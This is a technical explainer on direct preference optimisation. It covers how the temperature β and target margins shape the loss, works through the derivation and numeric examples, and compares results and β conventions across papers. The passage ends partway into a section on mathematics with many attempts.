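# Temperature and the preference margin in direct preference optimisation

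## How direct preference optimisation turns comparisons into a training loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers. Each comparison contains a prompt, two answers and a label recording which answer a judge preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a shorter route to the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. DPO replaces both stages with a single loss, computed directly on the pairs. Developers of open models still use it. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, all from 2025, as examples, though he judges that DPO leads to a solid model rather than the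 best one.

The user has to choose one number in the loss, the temperature β. Several variants add another, a target for how far the preferred answer should score above the rejected one. Researchers disagree about how these numbers affect the trained model, and much of the disagreement stems from particular steps in the derivation of the loss.

### Answers, pairs and the reference model

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step probabilities, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, so its logarithm is a sum:

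$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and $y_t$ is the t-th token of the answer. π is the policy, a reinforcement learning term for the model viewed as a probability distribution over answers.

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a software library for this kind of training, gives an example with the prompt "The sky is", the preferred answer " blue." and the dispreferred answer " green." Suppose the model gives " blue" a log-probability of −0.9 and the full stop after it −0.1 (invented values, using natural logarithms). Adding these gives the answer a log-probability of −1.0, or a probability of about 0.37. Every extra token adds a number that is zero or negative, so long answers tend to have very low log-probabilities. Standard DPO uses the plain sum, but *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), a variant of DPO, divides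 it by the number of tokens, partly because of this length effect.

A preference pair is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ of a prompt, the winning response and the losing response. One of the datasets that Rafailov and colleagues used holds 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and a label showing which one a human chose. According to Lambert, most current DPO training uses labels from a strong model instead. In both cases, the label records only which response won, not how much better it was or whether either response was any good.

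The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before preference training. It serves as the fixed point from which to measure drift, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for limiting it. A reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and a policy trained to maximise reward without this limit may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

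### From rewards to preferences

To learn from comparisons one needs an assumption about how they come about. DPO takes over the one that RLHF normally makes, the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a numerical reward r, and that the chance of one answer beating another is the logistic function σ of the difference:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

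Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, note that one can read the reward as an Elo score, like a chess player's rating. If two answers have equal rewards, each has an even chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. No finite difference gives 100%, and critics of DPO later based their case for an upper limit on this fact. Because only differences count, adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged.

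In RLHF, developers fit the reward model by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the labelled pairs. They then tune the policy to maximise expected reward minus a charge for drift:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is where β first appears, as the price of one unit of KL divergence.

### The derivation

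Which policy would maximise that objective, if one could pick any distribution at all? Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, both terms fit inside one expectation. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log w(x, y)\big], \qquad w(x, y) = e^{r(x, y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

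This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and w, the reference probability weighted by reward. The obstacle is that w does not sum to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), makes it a proper distribution and leaves over a term, log Z(x), that does not depend on the policy and so has no effect on the minimisation. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), which settles the answer:

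$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{w(x, y)}{Z(x)} = \frac{e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward. If β = 0.1 and one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by e², or about 7.4. A smaller β would make this factor larger. β plays the same role as temperature in the Boltzmann distribution of physics, so "temperature", which Rafailov and colleagues call it in their code, is a natural name. β is separate from the sampling temperature T, which flattens or sharpens a finished model's probabilities when it generates text.

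The formula was known before DPO, but nobody could train with it directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The intractable term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so on substitution β log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of the optimal policy and the reference model. The last step is to put the policy under training in place of the unknown optimum and choose its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For one pair, the loss is

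$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

Each probability in h is conditional on the prompt x, and training minimises the average loss over the dataset. The letter h comes from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues. It stands for the gap: the policy's log-odds of the preferred over the dispreferred answer, minus the reference model's log-odds for the same pair.

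Rafailov and colleagues prove that this change of variables loses no generality. As long as the reference model gives every answer some probability, every reward function corresponds to exactly one policy through β log(π/π_ref), up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. DPO and RLHF share an optimum if the Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences correctly, but the proof does not establish where a finite training run on finite data will stop.

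The RLHF objective has an explicit KL term that penalises drift from the reference model, averaged over answers the policy generates. The DPO loss has no such term and uses only the two recorded answers in each pair. Only β and the reference model's log-probabilities remain from the original penalty.

Each gradient step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of βσ(−βh). The weight is close to β when the pair is badly misordered and shrinks as βh grows, but never reaches zero. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a summariser without any such weighting, it produced long strings of the word "when".

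### One pair by hand

Computing the loss for a pair takes four log-probabilities. For the sky example, let them be as follows.

| | " blue." (preferred) | " green." (dispreferred) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −1.0 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| Policy | −0.8 | −4.3 | 3.5 |

The gap is h = 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0, so training has multiplied the odds of "blue" over "green" by e², or 7.4. With β = 0.1, the default in both the original code and Hugging Face's library, βh is 0.2. The logistic function gives σ(0.2) = 0.550, and the loss is −log 0.550 = 0.598. Before training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so h is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, for any β.

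The preference probability implied by the loss is only 0.550, even though the policy now makes "blue" about 33 times as probable as "green". This is because the loss depends only on how much the log-odds have changed from the reference model's, scaled by β. The gap can also be positive on a pair where the policy still favours the losing answer. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training the preferred answer had the higher log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

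The loss also doesn't determine the gap unless β is known. At β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the same gap of 2 gives βh = 1 and a loss of 0.313. A gap of 10 at β = 0.1 gives the same loss, even though the odds have changed by a factor of about 22,000. For this reason, Kruzhilov (2026) warns in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* against comparing loss values between runs with different β.

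### Three quantities called "the margin"

The literature on DPO uses the word "margin" for several things that have to be kept apart.

| Name | Expression | In the sky example |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | h | 2.0 |
| Implicit reward margin | βh | 0.2 (at β = 0.1) |
| Target margin | γ, a constant chosen by the user | 0.5, say |

Kruzhilov uses "margin" for the gap itself, written Δ. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses "the DPO margin" for β times the gap, which is the reward difference that DPO computes from the policy. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) writes h for what it calls the implicit reward margin. Training software mostly uses "margin" for β times the gap. Hugging Face's library logs this quantity as "rewards/margins", and Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide to a training service, lists it as "margin". Anyone reading these logs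 therefore has to divide the logged value by β to learn how far the policy's odds have moved.

The target margin differs in that the user sets it in advance. Meng and colleagues subtract a constant γ inside the logistic function, so the preferred answer needs a larger reward advantage to reach the same loss. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes the general form as $-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - \gamma)$, which with DPO's rewards becomes −log σ(βh − γ). In the sky example, γ = 0.5 raises the loss from 0.598 to 0.854. Because γ is in units of reward, it corresponds to a gap h of γ/β, which is 5 in this example.

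Meng and colleagues describe γ as ensuring a minimum difference, which slightly overstates its effect. The logistic function is smooth, so the loss does not change abruptly at the target. A pair that has just reached the target still has a loss of log 2, and the push to widen the gap is as strong as at the first step of plain DPO. Values of γ do not carry over directly from SimPO to DPO, because SimPO's rewards are per-token averages and use no reference model.

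### What to control

Researchers divide over whether to control the scale applied to the gap, the size of the gap, or something other than the gap.

Controlling the scale means choosing β and relying on the derivation, in which β weights the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Sources disagree even about the direction of β's effect. Hugging Face's documentation states that a higher β means less deviation from the reference model, whereas *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026), a study of how abilities change as β varies, treats a larger β as stronger pressure from the preference data.

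A loss can control the size of the gap by setting a target for it. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), proposed by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, pulls the gap towards a finite value, while a target margin requires more separation than plain DPO does. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, treats the choice between a logistic likelihood and a finite margin as depending on which assumptions suit the data, with no loss correct in every case.

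The remaining option starts from a weakness in h itself. Suppose training had left the policy's log-probabilities at −2.8 for "blue" and −6.3 for "green". The log-odds are still 3.5, the gap is still 2.0 and the loss is still 0.598, but the probability of the right answer has fallen from 0.37 to 0.06, and the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raised this objection against both DPO and IPO, because they restrain the ratio between the two answers' probabilities but not the probabilities themselves. If this is the main danger, adjusting β or setting a target for the gap does not address it directly. Lambert doubts that the choice of loss matters much compared with the base model and the data.

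## The case for using temperature to control drift from the reference model

The oldest position in this dispute is that choosing β well is enough to control drift from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues never state this so strongly, but their derivation suggests it, since β sets the penalty for each unit of KL divergence and the loss needs no other setting. On this view, if a trained model has drifted too far, the penalty was too low, and the remedy is to raise β rather than add a second constant to the loss.

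### Three answers and a price

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the most likely answer has the lowest reward. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the products to sum to 1. At β = 1 the products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing them by their sum, 2.15, gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The same calculation at other values of β gives the following.

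| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Mean reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

The policy hardly differs from the reference model at β = 5, but at β = 0.1 it assigns almost all the probability to C and about one part in 80 million to A.

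The last two columns show how β controls the trade-off between reward and drift. Lowering β from 5 to 1 adds 0.47 to the mean reward and 0.29 to the KL divergence, a gain of about 1.6 in reward per unit of divergence. The gain falls to about 0.7 per unit from β = 1 to 0.5, and to about 0.3 from 0.5 to 0.1. The gain per unit always lies between the two values of β at the ends of the step, because the marginal gain at the optimum is exactly β. Choosing β therefore sets the minimum gain in reward per unit of divergence at which further drift is accepted.

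The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling both leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In DPO the Bradley–Terry model fixes that scale by making a reward difference of 1 correspond to a 73% preference. At the usual default of β = 0.1, the penalty on divergence is weak, because a unit of divergence need only raise the reward by 0.1, which is enough to turn an even preference into one of 52.5%.

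The position is attractive because the formula covers every possible answer, including those that no judge compared. It only multiplies reference probabilities, so any answer that the reference model could give remains possible. If the rewards span a range R, the odds of one answer against another cannot change by more than a factor of $e^{R/\beta}$. In the example R is 2, which limits the change to a factor of 7.4 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.5. A target for the gap sets no such limit for answers outside the pair.

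However, these assurances apply to the optimal policy, which a training run may not reach. They also assume finite rewards, which cannot be fitted to the data when every judge prefers the same answer. Lambert adds a practical drawback: in DPO, the dataset and β fix the final distance from the reference model in advance, whereas some reinforcement learning runs adjust the penalty during training.

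### Why sampling temperature is no substitute

The sampling temperature T also makes a distribution sharper or flatter, but lowering T differs from lowering β because it ignores the rewards and can only favour whatever was already most likely. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales. If A, B and C are single tokens, T = 0.5 squares the reference probabilities, giving 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, or 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after rescaling. The mean reward falls from 0.50 to 0.24, and C is left with 2% of the probability, compared with two thirds when β was set to 0.5.

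Things get a little subtler once training has built the rewards into the policy. Sampling such a policy at temperature T gives probabilities proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1/T}\; e^{r(x,y)/(\beta T)}$$

Lowering T now strengthens the effects of the rewards and the reference model's probabilities by the same factor. Sampling from the β = 1 policy at T = 0.5 gives the three answers probabilities of 0.23, 0.42 and 0.35. The best answer gains one percentage point, whereas retraining at β = 0.5 would have nearly doubled its probability. A developer who has set β too high therefore cannot make up for it by sampling at a low temperature.

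Sampling temperature can still change the results of a comparison. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare model summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. At T = 0, the DPO model won about 61% of the time, against 57% for a model trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. They had not meaningfully tuned β, so DPO may be able to do better than 61%. As T rose, the PPO model's win rate could fall to that of the untuned base model, while the DPO model's fell much less. Models trained with different values of β are therefore hard to compare unless they generate at the same T, or each at its own best T.

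### β as an exponent

Multiplying a logarithm by β is the same as raising the number inside it to the power β. Leaving out the reference model for a moment, the preference probability in the DPO loss becomes

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w)^{\beta}}{\pi(y_w)^{\beta} + \pi(y_l)^{\beta}}$$

Restoring the reference model replaces π with the ratio π/π_ref. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) uses this form to extend DPO from pairs to sets of answers. Each answer's chance of selection is proportional to its strength, (π/π_ref)^β.

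An exponent below 1 flattens. At β = 0.1 the loss takes the tenth root of any change in the odds, so a large change in the policy counts as a mild preference. Seen from the other side, a mild preference in the data calls for a large change in the policy. If judges prefer one answer 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, and a policy that fits them exactly must satisfy

$$\frac{\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} = 4^{1/\beta}$$

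The right-hand side is 1.3 at β = 5, 4 at β = 1 and 16 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 it is 4¹⁰, or about a million.

A millionfold change in the odds is drastic for a one-word answer, but most answers are longer and spread the change over many tokens. If the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the policy makes each of them about 5% more probable, the odds grow by a factor of a million even if the other answer's probability stays the same. So β = 0.1 allows only a slight change per token in a long answer but a drastic one in a short answer, which matters when a dataset contains both.

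The exponent also explains why β is called both a temperature and an inverse temperature. Gupta and colleagues call it an inverse temperature because it multiplies the log-ratio inside the loss. "Temperature" fits the optimal policy, where β divides the reward. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), which fine-tunes GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's DPO service, avoids the confusion by reporting reciprocals. It lists settings of 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 as 0.5, 2, 5 and 20, so a larger number means stronger pressure from the preferences.

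### Moving a trained model to another β

If β really does fix how far the policy moves along a known path, it should be possible to slide a finished model along that path without training it again. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, worked out how. Take a policy that is optimal at β and ask for the one that is optimal at β/λ, where λ is any positive number. Dividing β by λ multiplies the exponent by λ:

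$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\big(e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)^{\lambda}$$

The reward is unknown, but the policy already in hand reveals it. By the original formula, $e^{r/\beta}$ equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*_\beta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Z(x) is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it disappears in the rescaling, and what remains is

$$\pi^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\lambda}\;\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x)^{\lambda}$$

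This is a geometric mixture, a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities. It equals the reference model at λ = 0 and the trained policy at λ = 1. Values of λ between 0 and 1 correspond to a higher β than the one used in training, and values above 1 correspond to a lower β.

We can check this with the three answers. Going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 requires λ = 2, so we square each trained probability and divide the result by that answer's reference probability. This gives 0.13, 0.48 and 1.18. Dividing these by their sum gives 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, which match the table's row for β = 0.5.

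For real answers the rescaling would need a sum over every possible text. Liu and colleagues therefore mix one token at a time. A language model produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. With z for the logits, the mixed model draws its next token from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda\, z_{\text{trained}} + (1-\lambda)\, z_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

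This is an approximation, because rescaling at every token differs from rescaling once over whole answers. It also requires running two models, which doubles memory use and generation time. Liu and colleagues recommend it mainly as a way to find a promising β with little compute, after which the developer can retrain at that value alone.

Liu and colleagues' experiments also test whether changing β moves the model along a single path. If models trained at different values of β were unrelated, mixing one of them with the reference model would not predict the others. In the main test, they trained T5-Large, a Google language model, to summarise Reddit posts at β = 0.1. They then used values of λ from 0.5 to 10 to imitate β from 0.2 down to 0.01, retrained a model at each of those β values, and had Google's PaLM 2 judge summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixed and retrained models had similar win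 rates, even for λ above 1. But as λ grew, they diverged in how often they gave the human-preferred summary the higher log-probability per token. Very large values of λ also damaged the text, with one chat model running its words together at λ = 10.

Liu and colleagues repeated that reinforcement learning test with DPO, and the performance of mixed and retrained models was again correlated. However, the reinforcement learning model at β = 0.1 did better with a lower β, while the DPO model at β = 0.1 did better with a higher one. The two methods share an optimum in theory, but these results suggest that a value of β that works in RLHF may be a poor guide to DPO.

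The best evidence for the original view comes from the same work. Zephyr-7B is a 2023 chat model that its developers trained with DPO at β = 0.1. Varying λ suggested that doubling β would barely lower the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality that GPT-4 marks out of 10. Liu and colleagues retrained the model at β = 0.2 to check this prediction.

| | Reference model | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
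|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | – | 7.23 | 7.37 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 36.5 | 30.0 | 12.7 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions (%) | 43.6 | 54.7 | 57.5 |
| Average of six ability tests (%) | 59.8 | 61.6 | 59.2 |

Training at β = 0.1 reduced the model's mathematics score by almost two thirds. Doubling β reversed about three quarters of that drop and made results elsewhere only slightly worse, without changing the form of the loss function. The comparison used one training run per setting, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the 17-point difference in mathematics is unlikely to be due to chance.

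Later work has extended the mixture. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trains a single model to imitate the mixed distribution, so there is no need to run two. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same mixture at each step of an image-generating diffusion model and reports that values of λ between 0 and 1 are the most stable and perform best.

### Whether a higher β holds the policy back

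Rafailov and colleagues tested the trade-off between reward and drift directly in one setting, where GPT-2-large continued film reviews and the true reward was a classifier's estimate of how positive the text was. This let them plot the true reward against KL divergence from the reference model. They trained DPO at β = 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 and measured each model every 100 steps. At every level of divergence, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO, even when PPO had access to the true reward. This is good evidence that DPO trades drift for reward efficiently, but weaker evidence that β determines how much drift occurs, because the plotted points come from different stages of training as well as different values of β.

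Two experiments test that second claim, and both results match what the original view predicts. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trains Ministral-8B, a small open model, on legal preference data. Accuracy was 70.1% at β = 0.01, 71.8% at 0.05, and highest at 0.1. The lowest setting made the model forget too much of its earlier instruction-following, as reflected in lower conciseness scores. *Scaffold-Conditioned Preference Triplets for Controllable Molecular Optimization with Large Language Models* (2026) has a model edit molecules to improve their properties. With the learning rate held fixed, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 produced smaller edits and molecules slightly closer to the originals. Lowering the learning rate also made the edits smaller, so β is not the only setting that limits drift.

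In a much larger experiment, reported in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, over a grid of learning rates and values of β. At 4 billion parameters, the best setting scored 295 Elo points above the worst, which means that the best model would win about 84% of direct comparisons with the worst. The best setting gained 176 points over the starting model, while the worst settings left the model below where it began. Because the grid varied the learning rate together with β, these differences can't be attributed to β alone.

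The same results suggest that tuning β is harder than "tuning is enough" implies. On the main dataset, the best β for average performance was 0.01 at every model size. This was the lowest value in the grid, so the true optimum may be lower still. When Mahadik and colleagues switched to another preference dataset, the setting chosen on the first one was the worst of the nine they compared at both 8 and 14 billion parameters. They also couldn't find good settings by choosing the lowest loss on held-out pairs. On a scale from 0 for the best setting to 1 for the worst, the settings chosen this way averaged between 0.50 and 0.62, depending on the benchmarks. A developer who relies on β therefore has to tune it again for each model and dataset, and judge the results by what the model writes.

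### The values that developers report

Published values of β range from thousandths to 10, mostly because of differences in units rather than disagreement over how much drift to allow.

For standard DPO, the usual β is still the original default of 0.1. Several open models use much larger values. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open post-training recipe, gives β = 5 for models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. In its comparison of standard DPO, SimPO and length-normalised DPO, only length-normalised DPO improved on the starting checkpoint overall. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives β = 5 for all three of its DPO runs, on models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. *GAW-PO* (2026), a study of token weighting, runs standard DPO at 0.1 and SimPO at 10 as baselines.

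| Source | Log-probabilities | β |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Summed | 0.1 (0.5 for summaries) |
| *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* | Summed | 0.1, best in a sweep |
| Mahadik and colleagues | Summed | 0.01, best in a sweep |
| *Tulu 3* | Averaged | 5 |
| *Olmo 3* | Averaged | 5 |
| *GAW-PO*, DPO baseline | Summed | 0.1 |
| *GAW-PO*, SimPO baseline | Averaged, no reference model | 10 |

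Not all of these numbers come from careful searches. The Olmo 3 developers varied the learning rate and the amount of preference data but kept everything else fixed, including β. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), another open release, swept β along with the learning rate and batch size for standard, length-normalised and online DPO.

The middle column of the table accounts for most of the spread. The length-normalised form divides an answer's summed log-ratio by its number of tokens, so β has to grow by about the same factor to keep the loss the same size. If both answers have L tokens, a β of 5 on the averaged log-ratio is equivalent to a β of 5/L on the summed one, which is 0.05 for 100 tokens, 0.01 for 500 and 0.001 for 5,000. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies this conversion explicitly, multiplying a summed-form β of 0.05 by the typical answer length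 in the training data, defined as the median over pairs of the average length within each pair.

So for 300-token answers, a β of 5 is six times looser than the default of 0.1, even though the number is fifty times larger. It may also be close to what Mahadik and colleagues found. Their main dataset was the one released for Olmo 3's instruction-following model, and with 500-token answers, their preferred 0.01 and Olmo's 5 would be the same setting.

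Using a β suited to summed log-probabilities can ruin a training run if the method averages them instead. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) set β to 0.1 for every method to keep the comparison even. SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens, collapsed at that value over three epochs of training, so the experimenters had to go back to a β of 2.5 and a single epoch.

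The conversion is exact only when both answers have the same length. With averaging, the coefficient on drift in an answer's total log-probability is β divided by the answer's length, so a 1,000-token answer can drift ten times as far as a 100-token one for the same penalty. The KL penalty in the original objective has no such adjustment for length. The summed and averaged gaps can even have opposite signs. Suppose training has lowered the log-probability of a 100-token preferred answer by 5 and that of a 400-token dispreferred answer by 12. The summed gap is +7, which counts as progress. Per token, the preferred answer has lost 0.05 and the dispreferred one only 0.03, so the averaged gap is −0.02 and the pair counts as misordered. Since β is positive and only rescales the gap, no value of β can give the two gaps the same sign for that pair.

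## The case that one temperature does several jobs

Critics of tuning β alone argue that this one number affects how varied the policy's answers are, how much label noise the loss allows for, and how large each training step is. If they are right, a developer who raises β to limit drift also changes all three.

### Splitting the KL penalty

The KL divergence from the reference model is the difference between two averages over the policy's own answers:

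$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The entropy H(π), the average of −log π, is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref), the average of −log π_ref, is high when the policy produces answers that are unlikely under the reference model. A KL penalty with weight β therefore rewards variety and penalises such answers at the same rate.

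Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, gave the two terms separate weights, as did Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. With α as the weight on entropy and β as the weight on the reference model, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

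The derivation of DPO's optimal policy carries over, except that one now divides the objective by −α instead of −β. This turns the reward into r/α and raises the reference probability to the power β/α, so the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\; e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

Solving for the reward gives α log π* − β log π_ref plus a term that cancels as it does in DPO. Write ℓ for the policy's log-odds of the preferred over the dispreferred answer, and ℓ_ref for the reference model's. The loss for one pair is then

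$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\alpha\, \ell - \beta\, \ell_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Setting α = β recovers DPO. In code, the only change is the coefficient on the policy's log-probabilities.

In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, ordinary DPO gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. Doubling only the entropy weight, to α = 1, gives 0.17, 0.32 and 0.51, which is a flatter distribution with the same order. Doubling the weight on the reference model as well gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. B overtakes C because the reference model now counts for more relative to the reward.

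The new optimum is the DPO optimum for the same β, raised to the power β/α and rescaled. The ratio α/β is therefore a sampling temperature for whole answers. The usual sampling temperature applies to each token separately and can change which answer is more likely. For example, if answer A has token probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and answer B has 0.4 and 0.7, then A is slightly more likely, at 0.30 to 0.28. A's second token has five alternatives at 0.1 each, while B's has one at 0.3. A temperature of 2 on whole answers would keep A ahead, but sampling each token at T = 2 reduces A to 0.17 and B only to 0.27.

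The letters vary between sources, which makes the results easy to misread.

| Source | Weight on the policy's log-odds | Weight on the reference model's log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | α | β |
| Omura and colleagues | αβ | β |

An α of 0.9 in Omura and colleagues' notation is the same as a ratio α/β of 0.9 in Slocum and colleagues' notation. A ratio below 1 sharpens the policy, and a ratio above 1 flattens it. The rest of this section uses the ratio α/β.

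### Sharper or flatter answers

Omura and colleagues wanted a sharper policy. They noted that developers often sample at temperatures below 1 to get better answers, and reasoned that it would be better to train the model to be sharper. They trained a version of Mistral-7B, a 2023 open model, at β = 0.01 with three random seeds per setting. The table shows entropy per token, Self-BLEU (how similar a model's answers are to each other), and scores on school mathematics, coding and instruction following.

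| Ratio α/β | Entropy | Self-BLEU | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.72 | 0.25 | – | – | – |
| 1 (DPO) | 1.32 | 0.33 | 26.4 | 28.8 | 59.6 |
| 0.95 | 1.22 | 0.34 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 60.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.36 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 60.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 59.9 |

The effect on variety is large and consistent, but the gains in ability are one or two points, and on GSM8K the standard errors are about as large as the gain. With Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model, sharpening made coding worse.

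Lowering the ratio to 0.9 reduces the entropy weight from 0.01 to 0.009, so Omura and colleagues also trained ordinary DPO at β = 0.009 as a control. Both runs divide the reward by the same number and differ only in the weight on the reference model. The control scored 25.1% on GSM8K and 26.4% on HumanEval, no better than ordinary DPO at β = 0.01, so lowering β did not reproduce the effect of lowering the entropy weight alone.

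Slocum and colleagues wanted the opposite. When 80% of judges prefer one answer, a policy fitted at β = 0.1 changes the odds by a factor of about a million, as calculated earlier, and the minority's answer almost disappears. With α = 1 and a reference model that rates both answers equally, the optimal odds are 4 to 1, the same as among the judges. In practice, they found that the best ratios lay between DPO and this proportional setting. They suggest that some disagreement between judges is error, which a policy favouring the majority filters out. Judges disagreed 37% of the time in their dialogue data.

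They first tested diversity on chat, training another Mistral-7B model at β = 0.1 with ratios from 1 to 11. They paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures, and in all nine combinations raising the ratio gave a better trade-off than sampling DPO at a higher temperature. Raising the ratio also did better than sampling methods that also discard unlikely tokens in six of the nine. DPO at T = 1.4 already produced strings of non-words, while a ratio of 2 gave similar diversity in mostly readable text.

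The second test was mathematics with many attempts, where a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct.

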